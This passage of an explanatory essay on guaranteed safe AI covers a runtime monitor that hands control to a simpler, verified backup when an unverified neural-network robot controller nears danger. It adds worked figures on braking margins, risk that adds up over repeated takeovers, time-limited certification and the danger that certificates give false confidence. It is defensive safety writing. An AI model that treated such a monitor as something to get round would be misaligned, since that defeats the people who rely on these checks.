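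The main controller can be a large, unverified network, because the monitor only has to look one step ahead. The proof covers the monitor and the backup controller instead, and both can be much simpler than the network. This is a good answer to the objection that networks are too big to analyse.

The backup still depends on the model. If the floor allows braking of only 0.8, the robot needs 2.5 metres to stop and goes over the edge. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore suggest giving the backup weaker assumptions about the environment than the main system. Assuming a braking limit of 0.5 would make the robot start braking about 4 metres away, which would make every trip slower but let it stop in time on a much more slippery floor.

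The risk also adds up with repeated use. If each takeover carries a risk of at most 0.1% and the backup takes over eight times in a shift, the risk for the shift is at most 0.8%. Some machines also have no safe way to stop. A wheeled robot can usually brake and wait, but a walking robot that stops mid-step falls over, and a parked robot may be in the path of a forklift.

Supporters of guaranteed safe AI also suggest approving a system for a limited period, after which it shuts down or switches to a safe mode unless it passes a new check. Approval to use the ledge could end on 30 November, and the company would have to measure the winter floor before the robot could use the ledge again.

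### Does a certificate create false confidence?

Managers may think a certificate covers more than it does and drop other safeguards, which could cause harm. Suppose the old policy would fall from a ledge on 7% of crossings, but a person watching prevents 80% of those falls, so the actual rate is 1.4%. If the company switches to a certified policy that falls on 2% of crossings and sends the watcher home, the rate rises to 2%, even though the new policy is much better on its own.

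Some evidence supports the first half of the objection. Hatfield-Dodds, who favors using formal verification alongside other methods, says that many papers substantially over-claim. Some people who work on guaranteed safe AI concede that "guaranteed" is a misleading name for one layer of protection among several.

The claim that a certificate leads people to relax other safeguards rests on argument, and no study seems to have tested it. In its cybersecurity work, ARIA still attacks every system that its teams verify, but specialists designed that programme, and they may behave differently from a warehouse manager with a deadline. Researchers could test the claim without much difficulty by giving safety engineers the same file on a robot, with a certificate in half the copies, and comparing how many field trials and how much supervision each group demands.

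Until someone runs it, companies can print the conditions next to the figure. The ledge certificate might read: "Falls on at most 7% of crossings, software version 12, braking of at least 1 metre per second every second, no forklifts, valid until 30 November." A manager who reads that knows to ask whether the 7% limit still holds if forklifts are introduced.
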